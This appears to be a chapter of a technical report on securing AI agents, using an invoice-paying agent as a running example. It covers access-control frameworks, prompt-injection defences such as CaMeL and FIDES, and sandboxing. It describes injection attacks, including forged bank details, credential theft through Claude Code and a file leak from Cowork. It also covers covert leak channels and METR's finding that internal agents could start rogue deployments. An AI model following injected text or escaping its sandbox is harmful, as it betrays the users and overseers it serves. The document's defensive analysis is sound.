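In AC4A, each application supplies two functions. The first uses a call's arguments to determine which permissions it needs, so a request for events from 1 to 31 July needs permission to read July events. The second subtracts the permissions the agent has from those the call needs. If any remain, AC4A blocks the call. For an agent that uses a web browser, AC4A covers up the parts of the page that the agent may not see or click.

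Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A with a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking that used Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June's calendar could not read July's or add an event in June. It could search for flights but not book one until the user approved that flight, and it could not read the credit card without another permission. The researchers triggered forbidden requests deliberately. The demonstrations show that the checks work in those cases, but Sharma and Grossman did not measure how many attacks AC4A stops or how many legitimate tasks fail because of it.

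The framework has gaps that matter for invoices. It cannot yet express a condition such as "under $200" without treating small purchases as a separate resource. Permissions last until someone removes them, so an agent allowed to change one event on a date could later delete another event on that date. Someone also has to maintain the mapping between web pages and permissions, and any page element missing from the mapping stays visible, whereas a fail-safe default would hide it.

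### A mandatory access control framework

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework called SEAgent. It labels each tool by what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive its action is, and whether its output is trustworthy or private. As the agent works, SEAgent records the flow of information between users, agents, tools and databases. Before each tool call, it checks that record against rules the model cannot change. One rule blocks a moderately or highly sensitive write if unfiltered outside information appears earlier in the recorded flow.

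Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent against simulated attacks. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, workplace chat and office tasks, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On an extended version of InjecAgent, instructions planted in a database led the unprotected agent to cause simulated physical harm in 80% of cases, and SEAgent reduced this to zero. There was no large benchmark for attacks between agents, so the researchers relied on a case study in which a malicious search agent asked a smart-lock agent to open a front door and SEAgent blocked the call.

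The test for lost tasks used API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and 52 tools. When each task was given as a single request, SEAgent's tool calls were correct slightly more often than the unprotected agent's on one-tool tasks, but less often on two-tool tasks (71.34% against 79.27%). In conversations with several turns, where SEAgent also used its memory component, average correctness fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, and on two-tool tasks it fell from 74.39% to 50%. The tests with several agents ran without labels or policies, so they do not show how many tasks would fail in those settings because of the rules.

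The security and task results come from different benchmarks, so they don't show whether SEAgent can stop attacks and still complete legitimate work on the same tasks. SEAgent wrongly blocked two legitimate API-Bank tasks in which the agent read Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, although anyone can edit it. The invoice agent reads an outsider's email before preparing each payment, so SEAgent's published rule would block all 500 payments a day. If the company labelled the inbox as trusted to avoid this, it would lose the rule's protection.

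SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, so a missing rule or a wrong label can let an attack through. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them to, which excludes cases such as an agent renewing a subscription because doing so seems helpful.

### Access control in current deployments

Many services that agents connect to lack much simpler protections. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined MCP servers, which give agents access to tools and accounts. The researchers found 28,715 candidates through two search engines for internet-connected systems, and 7,973 of them responded as MCP servers when contacted. Of those, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools without any authentication, 29% used fixed tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth.

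The headline figure overstates the danger. Most of the open servers the researchers examined in a random sample were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records in a company's internal customer database, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The most common flaws affected 96.6% of the servers and involved automatic registration, in which a server accepts new client programs without an administrator's involvement. Many of the flaws could expose private information or let an attacker take over a user's account. In 81 cases, the MCP server also had access to another service on the user's behalf, so a flaw in the MCP server could put the user's account on that service at risk too.

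These 119 servers are not typical of all 2,428 that used OAuth. The researchers tested only servers with automatic registration and had to leave out 316 behind strict corporate access controls, so better-protected servers were less likely to be tested. MCP's history may explain some of the flaws. Its first version, in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers, and OAuth became part of the specification in March 2025.

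There is less public evidence about agents inside AI companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the independent evaluator METR assessed whether agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

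This suggests that some internal agents had enough authority to start others without approval. The finding covers the four companies together, so it does not show how much authority any one of them gives its agents. The companies could redact non-public information or withdraw without explanation. METR reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

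### Broad and narrow grants for the invoice agent

The table below compares three grants the company could issue. We assume that none of the 500 daily invoices exceeds €5,000 and that genuine payments total less than €300,000 a day. The narrow grants cover one invoice each, and the agent has its own account.

| | Broad grant | Narrow grant, drafts only | Narrow grant with release |
|---|---|---|---|
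| **Identity and duration** | The manager's login, with no expiry | The agent's account, for one hour | The agent's account, for one hour |
| **Reading** | All mail and contracts the manager can open | One email thread and that supplier's contract | Same as drafts only |
| **Payments** | Prepare and release any payment | Prepare one payment of up to €5,000 to the supplier's registered account | Also release that payment, within a shared limit of €300,000 a day |
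| **Sending mail** | To anyone | To the supplier's registered address | Same as drafts only |
| **Delegation** | Everything | Reading only | Reading only |
| **Worst financial loss** | The entire account balance | None until a person releases a bad draft | €300,000 a day, paid to registered suppliers |
| **Worst disclosure** | Every contract and email the manager can open, sent to anyone | One supplier's thread and contract, sent to that supplier | Same as drafts only |

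Without the shared limit, the agent could again release €2.5 million a day. The same loss is possible even if the agent can only write drafts, if a clerk signs them all without reading them.

Ordinary code can choose the supplier for each grant by looking up the sender's address in the supplier register. The model must not make this choice, because an injected instruction could determine which supplier it picks. If an outsider forges a supplier's address, the agent may open the wrong contract, but its reply goes to the real supplier. A clerk handles invoices that come from unknown addresses or need a second contract, so the narrow grants create extra work.

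The limits on disclosure also require a fresh context for each invoice. If the agent handles all 500 invoices in one session, the first supplier's contract is still in its context when it writes to the second, and restricting what it can read from then on can't prevent it from revealing the first supplier's prices.

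## Keeping outside content from directing the agent

Narrow credentials limit what the invoice agent can do, but they don't prevent outsiders from influencing how it uses them. The agent reads suppliers' emails in the same context as the manager's request, so either can influence its next tool call. This makes prompt injection an architectural problem, because the agent reads outsiders' text while it has authority to act for the company.

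The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone will completely eliminate prompt injection. Its December 2025 article by David C, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, starts with SQL injection, an older flaw in websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor types text into a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text.

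A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as commands. Developers can train a model to prioritize certain instructions, mark outside text as data, or search it for attacks. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction the technology lacks, so he thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

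David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Capabilities could have fixed Hardy's compiler, but he sees no equivalent fix for a model. He therefore advises designers to ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, and to limit the agent's actions with safeguards outside the model. If a system's owner cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

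He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A supplier may submit an invoice and ask when the company will pay. Under this rule, an agent that has read a supplier's email could do only those two things, so it could not prepare the payment. The designs described below try to avoid this restriction by using separate models for reading and planning.

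### Training and filtering

By David C's argument, developers can't guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in outside text, but they may still be able to make failures rare. They train their models to ignore such instructions and add safeguards such as classifiers, which flag suspicious content. The table gives attack success rates for three versions of Anthropic's model Claude.

| Model | Setting | Attempts or scenarios | Attack success |
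|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Web browser | 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% of attacks without safeguards, 1.4% with improved ones |
| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 200 attempts | 0% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended reasoning | 1 attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended reasoning | 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
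| Opus 5 | Web browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5 | General injection test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic published the Opus 4.5 figures itself. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from that model's February 2026 system card, the testing report a developer publishes with a model. The Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and don't cover the newer models Anthropic has released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews a November system card with its own section on injection.

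The Opus 4.5 figures give the share of individual attacks that worked, so they can't be compared directly with the 200-attempt figures for Opus 4.6, which count a breach if any attempt succeeded. The rate for one attempt also doesn't predict the rate for many. If every attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be 79%. The measured rate after 200 attempts was no higher than that, so some scenarios are probably easy to breach while others withstand many attempts.

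A fraudster can send the invoice company as many emails as they like, so the success rates for repeated attempts matter most. The result for Opus 5, no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, even if real attacks resemble the ones in the test.

Progress is also uneven. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes from the same card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection. Both can be right, because a model can improve on one test and get worse on another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when attacks came directly through chat and higher ones when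 they came through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach the invoice agent.

In 2025, researchers defeated most of the published defences they tested by using adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to each defence. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, notes that the best-known attacks on agents are still research demonstrations. But it cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025.

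Training and filtering are worth having because they make successful attacks rarer, but they don't reduce the blast radius.

### The dual-model pattern

The alternative is to accept that outside text can take over any model that reads it, and to arrange the system so that this model can do little. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the calls and carries data between them. A request to summarise the latest email goes as follows:

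1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it as a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of that variable. The controller inserts the text, and the quarantined model writes the summary.
4. The controller stores the summary as a second variable and displays it when the privileged model asks for it by name.

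The privileged model never receives the email or the summary, so an instruction hidden in the email cannot reach the model that can use the tools. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes outside text to the privileged model removes the protection. The pattern also depends on the user's own request being safe, so it fails if someone tricks the user into pasting in an attacker's text.

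Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, found another weakness in the dual-model pattern, which protects the sequence of actions but not the values that go into them. For example, a user might ask the assistant to send Bob a document when Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sound plan to find the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model finds the address, and malicious text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The plan then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker.

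### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (2025) to protect the values too. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model sees only the user's request, which it turns into a short program in a restricted form of Python before any model reads the outside text. When the program needs a value from that text, it calls a quarantined model, which must return the value in a specified format, such as an email address.

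A custom interpreter then runs the program line by line and tracks which variables were derived from which others. If the program extracts an address from an email, the address counts as untrusted because the email does. Each variable also has tags that record its source and who may read it. Debenedetti and colleagues call these tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe data instead of granting access to it.

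Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against that tool's policy. Reading the last email might always be allowed, while sending a message might require a recipient the user already trusts. If the recipient fails the check, the system refuses the call or asks the user. The check doesn't depend on the quarantined model's judgment, so it still applies if that model has followed the attacker's text.

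The division also improves privacy, because the company that hosts the planning model never receives the contents of emails or files. Extracting values is easier than planning, so a smaller model on the user's own computer may be able to do it.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which labels data by source and sensitivity and enforces where labelled data may go. CaMeL applies the same kind of control to a program written in advance, while FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which a model chooses one tool call at a time and can respond to what it finds.

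Every piece of data in FIDES has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing who may read it. A combination of two pieces is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read the combination.

Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- A consequential call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted.
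- A call that sends data may go ahead only if every recipient is among that data's permitted readers.

The second policy limits who can receive what, but an injected instruction can still trigger a message. A deployer can also relax the first policy, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message body.

Labels are hard to carry through a language model because nobody can reliably tell which part of the context influenced its answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of everything in the context. If the invoice agent read one supplier's email directly, its whole context would become untrusted, and the first policy would block every payment from then on. To avoid this, FIDES checks each tool result before the planning model sees it, moves any part that would make the context's label stricter into a variable, and leaves the rest visible.

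The planning model can pass such a variable to another tool without reading it, or ask an isolated model a question about it. The deployer can limit the answer to yes or no, and FIDES records that limit in the label. A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email while blocking free text from it, because one bit can hardly carry an instruction. If the planning model opens the variable in full, it can still finish the conversation, but consequential calls will fail.

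The reader labels also address the problem of handling 500 invoices in one session. If a reply drew on the first supplier's contract, which only that supplier and company staff may read, FIDES would block the agent from sending it to the second supplier. But if both contracts were in the context, the agent could not answer either supplier, because only company staff may read both. The agent therefore has to keep the contracts in variables, outside its context.

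The formal guarantee covers data that the system copies into a call or a message, but not what an observer might infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. It also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it does not cover misleading descriptions, which Jing and colleagues count among the failures at the agent-tool boundary.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. This fell to 20 with a defence in which the model discards unneeded tools at the start, and to 21 with FIDES when its policies were switched off. With policies on, no attack succeeded against FIDES or even against the ordinary agent. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted a few successes, but the researchers checked these by hand and found blocked calls,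 actions the policies permitted, or altered text that had not changed what the agent did.

The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company can't label fields this way because it has no list of future attacks, so it may trust a field that an attacker can write to.

The next table shows the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack. The averages give each environment equal weight.

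| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

FIDES completed more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies, but far fewer than an agent with no protection. Part of the gap came from GPT-4o, which confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably fail fewer tasks because of such errors.

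A better model will not complete the tasks that the policies block on purpose. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a transfer, and FIDES blocks this because the file is untrusted. These tasks are the most similar to processing invoices.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The FIDES test used different policies, so the two figures cannot be used to rank the designs.

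Later work applies the same idea to other parts of an agent. *Flowsh* (2026) is a shell with information-flow control, and it cites SPIDES, which applies such control to agents that use a browser. Ji and colleagues' SEAgent also belongs to this group. Other research tries to make the labels less strict. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds the part of the context that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from that part alone, so that unrelated outside text no longer taints it.

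### A changed bank account in an invoice

Suppose an email from a registered supplier's address contains an invoice and a sentence saying that the supplier has changed banks, with a new account number. The manager has asked the agent to prepare payments for new invoices. Under CaMeL's design, the privileged model might write this program before the system opens the email:

```
email   = read_next_invoice()
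record  = find_in_register(email.sender)
details = ask_quarantined_model("Find amount and number", email)
prepare_payment(account=record.account,
                amount=details.amount,
                reference=details.number)
```

The sentence about the bank cannot add a step that changes the supplier register, because the program is already written when the quarantined model reads the sentence. The model may well follow the instruction, but it can return only an amount and an invoice number, so the payment goes to the account in the register.

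The privileged model could instead have written a program that takes the account number from the invoice. With the dual-model pattern alone, the money would then go to the stranger. CaMeL records that the account number came from the email, so if the company had written a policy that accepts only accounts from the register, the call would be stopped. The same policy would also stop a payment after a supplier had genuinely changed banks, and a clerk would have to confirm the change with the supplier by other means.

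The amount is harder to protect because it has to come from the invoice, so a policy that refused untrusted amounts would refuse every payment. If the email makes the quarantined model return €4,900 for a €600 invoice, CaMeL would prepare the payment, because the value is in the right format, under the €5,000 limit and in a field that the policy permits. A dishonest supplier could get the same result without an injection by writing the wrong amount on the invoice.

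Comparing the invoice with the contract helps only if the comparison is reliable. If ordinary code compares the amount with a price stored as a number, the email cannot influence the result. If a quarantined model reads both documents and answers whether they match, the false invoice can get the payment approved by misleading the model into answering "yes". This can happen even though a one-bit answer is too small to carry a new instruction.

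### Policies, open-ended tasks and misleading text

Debenedetti and colleagues themselves say that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection, and they count the policies, which users have to write and maintain, among its main burdens. Users who are asked for approval too often also get used to saying yes. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles with such policies himself.

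This burden depends on the agent. The invoice agent has perhaps five tools, and writing a rule for each might take an afternoon. Tallam and Miller warn that an organisation with hundreds of connected services would end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody audits centrally. The labels also need upkeep. FIDES infers who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although somebody may have shared it more widely. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could upgrade a document to "trusted" after a classifier has scanned it, but warn against weakening the guarantees this way. An attack that the classifier missed would also get past the policy.

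Open-ended tasks are a more basic difficulty. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of calls and one final response solve it whatever the data are. Forwarding the last three emails to a colleague is data-independent, and so is forwarding a summary of them if an isolated model writes it. Completing everything on a to-do list is data-dependent, because the list determines the actions. In AgentDojo, 5% of the office tasks are data-dependent, compared with about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. A coding agent that has to read a bug report and decide what to do about it also faces a data-dependent task.

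Yes-or-no questions and fixed lists of actions make some of these tasks possible again, but they require deciding beforehand what the agent might need to do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) collects similar designs, which deliberately keep agents from solving arbitrary tasks. According to the paper, general-purpose agents built on the current class of language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees.

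Text can also mislead without issuing a command. Costa and colleagues point out that an email can make an isolated model return an empty summary. This breaks no policy, because the agent still sends the summary to the right person. In an example from David C, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and hidden text in one of them tells the model to approve the candidate. The score is the system's whole output, so removing the model's tools would not prevent the harm. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final output to the user, so a false statement in a document can reach a person who then acts on it. They suggest scanning the output for such text, but the scan, like other filters, can miss some of it.

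The policies also don't prevent an agent's own mistakes. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' untrusted descriptions, and GPT-4o never asked about them. It guessed that a large payment was suspicious from the amount and changed the password. No untrusted text had influenced the decision, and AgentDojo counted the task as a success.

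### Adoption

In May 2026 McKerchar wrote that no production-grade version of CaMeL existed and that no mainstream harness had adopted it or the dual-model pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. Sophos sells the kind of security products he recommends instead, but his claim is specific enough that the makers of those harnesses could refute it if it were false.

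There is little evidence of mainstream adoption. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists FIDES among Microsoft's defences, but says only that Microsoft developed it, not that any product uses it. Archestra describes building the dual-model pattern into its own product, but it is a small vendor. It is unclear whether a large vendor has done the same since May.

The extra computation and setup work may be part of the reason. Tallam and Miller estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that checking ten emails can take more than ten seconds. That delay would annoy a customer in a chat window but hardly matter when an agent processes invoices unattended. Labels also take work to add. Costa and colleagues had to write wrappers around AgentDojo's tools to attach them.

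A deployer can ask a vendor whether the model that chooses tool calls also reads outside text, and whether code outside the model can block a call based on where its arguments came from. If the model reads outside text and no such code checks where the arguments came from, the deployer should assume that a supplier's email can direct every tool the agent can use.

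## Isolating the agent's code and its network access

Many agents have a tool that runs code, and no policy can list everything the code might do. Suppose the invoice agent writes short scripts to read the spreadsheets that some suppliers attach. If hidden text in a spreadsheet misdirects the model, an outsider decides what the scripts do. The company can limit the damage by isolating the code from the machine it runs on and by restricting its network access. These are separate decisions because isolated code may still be able to send data over the network.

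### From process restrictions to separate hardware

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices. A program opens a file, for example, by sending the kernel a request called a system call. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel the confined code can reach.

The lightest option runs the code as an ordinary program and has the kernel refuse some of its requests, such as those to write outside one folder. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool of this kind for agents. A container also gives the code its own view of the file system and of other running programs, but the code's system calls still go to the host's kernel. As *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes, a single kernel bug therefore affects every container on the machine.

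A user-space kernel is a program that sits between the code and the real kernel and handles most system calls itself. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, uses one called gVisor. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs the VM on the host. MicroVMs, such as Amazon's Firecracker, leave out most of the simulated devices, so there is less code to attack. Separate hardware gives the code a physical computer to itself.

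| Option | Shared with the host | What one flaw could expose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, and anything the rules don't block | The whole machine, through a kernel flaw | Little; *Sandlock* aims to start in under 10 milliseconds |
| Container | The kernel | The host and every other container on it | Set-up that *Sandlock* calls out of proportion for a 50-millisecond script |
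| User-space kernel | A small part of the kernel | The restricted program that imitates the kernel, and the host only if a further flaw lets the code out | In *Caging the Agents*, 2 to 5 milliseconds per connection and file reads 20 to 40% slower; some build tools may not work |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor and the processor | The host and its other VMs, through a hypervisor flaw | A start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box* |
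| Separate hardware | The network and any shared services | Other machines, through a flaw in a shared service | A whole computer for each workload |

For the invoice agent, speed is a poor reason to choose weak isolation. If a microVM takes 300 milliseconds to start, starting a new one for each of 500 invoices adds two and a half minutes to the day's work. The delay matters more for a coding agent that runs thousands of short commands while a developer waits.

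The order in the table is approximate. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for Macs, accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs, but says that how microVMs compare with Seatbelt, the process restrictions built into macOS, depends on the attacker. It argues for microVMs on the grounds that an attacker would have to break out of the hypervisor to reach the host, and that cloud providers such as Amazon already rely on this barrier to run strangers' code. However, Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reports a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf VM cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills.

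### Choosing a level of network access

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which announced a sandbox for the company's coding agent Claude Code, explains why a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. Code with open network access can send out any key it finds on the disk. Restricting only the network is not enough, because code with unrestricted file access can easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

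Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal test in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that asked it, among other steps, to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's defences in the model look for departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. The company concluded that only controls in the environment could have prevented the theft, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

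The safest choice is no network access. The invoice agent's scripts can work this way because the harness fetches the attachments and makes the other tool calls from outside the sandbox. But a coding agent often has to download software components before it can test anything. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the cloud version of Codex handles this in two phases. The set-up phase can use the internet to install the components that the user has specified. The system then removes any secrets needed for the set-up, and the agent starts with the network off by default.

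A list of approved sites lets the agent's code contact those sites and blocks all others. This suits an agent that needs two or three services, but somebody has to keep the list short and know what each site allows.

An agent can read web content without contacting live sites by using a cached copy. By default, Codex searches an index of web results that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, so the agent does not send site owners requests that could carry data. The index also reduces the agent's exposure to injected instructions but may still contain some, so OpenAI advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

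Open network access is the most convenient choice, but it lets the code send anything in the sandbox anywhere. The company can then protect data only by keeping it out of the sandbox.

### Proxies and package stores

A sandbox with a list of approved destinations usually reaches the internet through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each request and forwards the ones the list allows. The proxy is part of the security boundary, because a mistake in it can let data out even if the rest of the sandbox is sound.

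Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a VM and uses a proxy to limit network requests to approved sites. These included Anthropic's own servers, since the product cannot work without them. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy had checked where the request was going but not whose account it used. Anthropic now treats approving a site as allowing every function the site offers, and Cowork's proxy accepts only requests that carry the VM's own session token.

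More detailed network rules would also help. *Sandlock* points out that common sandboxes have no built-in way to distinguish between types of web request, so they cannot let code read from a site while forbidding uploads to it.

A package store poses a similar risk. It downloads software components for sandboxes that have no internet access of their own. If code in a sandbox exploits a flaw to take over the store, it gains the store's internet access and may be able to reach every other workload that fetches components there.

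Anthropic found that hypervisors, gVisor and the kernel's system-call filter were dependable across its products, while the proxy it built itself failed. It attributes this to the standard components having withstood attackers for much longer. This is only one company's experience, but it suggests that a deployer should first review the components it has built itself.

### Lampson's confinement problem

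A sandbox can leak even if it contains no mistakes. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to prevent the program from passing the data to its owner. He observes that a program that works badly at least leaves wrong results as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. He describes three types of channel:

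- Storage channels use anything that the program can change and an outsider can later read. A file is the obvious case, but even whether a file is in use can signal one bit.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, which can have data encoded in it.
- Covert channels were never intended for communication. By varying how hard it works the computer, a program can send a signal to another program that measures how fast the machine is running.

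Lampson's first rule, that a confined program may not call any other program, would prevent all of this, but he calls it "quite impractical" because it rules out even ordinary requests to the operating system. His weaker rule is that any program the confined program calls must either be trusted not to leak or be confined too. A proxy or package store cannot be fully confined, since its purpose is to contact the outside world, so it has to be trustworthy, and the company must be able to justify that trust.

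Patching does not remove most covert channels, which *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. The operating system could disguise a program's effects, for instance by slowing the program down, but Lampson warns that this may take a lot of resources. A less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

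The invoice agent's replies to suppliers are a legitimate channel, like the bill. A reply the agent writes freely can contain a whole contract, but if the agent can only choose among four standard replies, each carries at most two bits. A day's 500 replies would then carry at most 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text.

A vendor that claims complete isolation should be able to say which channels remain and how much data they can carry. When Anthropic launched Claude Code's sandbox, it wrote that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". The later leak from Cowork shows why such a claim is too strong, because the files left through a permitted route while the VM was working as designed.

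Timing channels are probably a smaller worry for most companies. They need a receiver that can observe the same machine, and Lampson notes that they may carry data very slowly. Separate hardware removes many of them, but the agent can still leak data through its replies.

### How coding agents isolate their work

Coding agents run more code than most agents, so their vendors have published detailed accounts of how they isolate it. The table shows the defaults for two OpenAI products and three Anthropic products.

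| Product | Isolation | Network access by default | What users can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | Process restrictions, with changes allowed only in the project's workspace | None for commands; cached web search | Turn on network access or live search, or remove the sandbox entirely |
| Codex in the cloud | Containers that OpenAI manages | Available during set-up, then off | Allow some sites or the whole internet |
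| Claude Code on the user's computer | Process restrictions, once the user switches on the sandbox | None until the user approves a site | Allow more folders and sites, or work without the sandbox |
| Claude Code on the web | A separate cloud sandbox for each session | An approved list | Choose no access or full access |
| Claude Cowork | A VM on the user's computer | An approved list | Choose which folder Claude can use and add connectors |

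The entry on network access for Claude Code on the web comes from Claude Almanac, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's documentation.

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in its internal use. This figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented. Replacing prompts with a sandbox still looks worthwhile, because Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of prompts, which suggests that many were paying little attention. The remaining prompts deserve more care than the old ones did, since some are requests to go beyond the sandbox.

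Users can remove both the sandbox and the approval prompts with one Codex option. With full access, Codex also switches from cached to live web search. The setting that gives commands network access poses a less obvious risk. According to OpenAI, this access is unrestricted unless the user also turns on a separate feature, off by default, that enforces rules about destinations. A developer who wants to download one component may therefore open the sandbox to the whole internet.

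OpenAI describes a centrally managed configuration that requires its own staff to use the sandbox and limits their web searches to the cache. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. If an organisation relies on the defaults without enforcing them, a developer can remove the protection by changing a setting.

According to Claude Almanac, administrators must change a setting to make Claude Code stop when its sandbox is unavailable, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Outsiders also reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the program asked the user whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user to agree before using those files.

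Claude Code keeps a process outside the sandbox that can run commands outside it too, so a persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval can remove the isolation for a command. In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the VM and nothing outside could grant an exception. But Cowork became unusable whenever the VM failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out of the VM and left only code execution inside. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the VM, and they now have no more isolation than other software the user installs.

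Cowork's strong isolation also prevented business customers' security software from monitoring activity inside the VM. Anthropic therefore let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but it admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

The advice for companies that build their own agents is stricter than the defaults on a laptop. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated computing such as VMs, separate environments for users who must not share data, and outgoing traffic only to approved destinations. To follow this advice, the invoice company could run each invoice's scripts in a fresh VM with no network access.

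### Why isolation weakens over time

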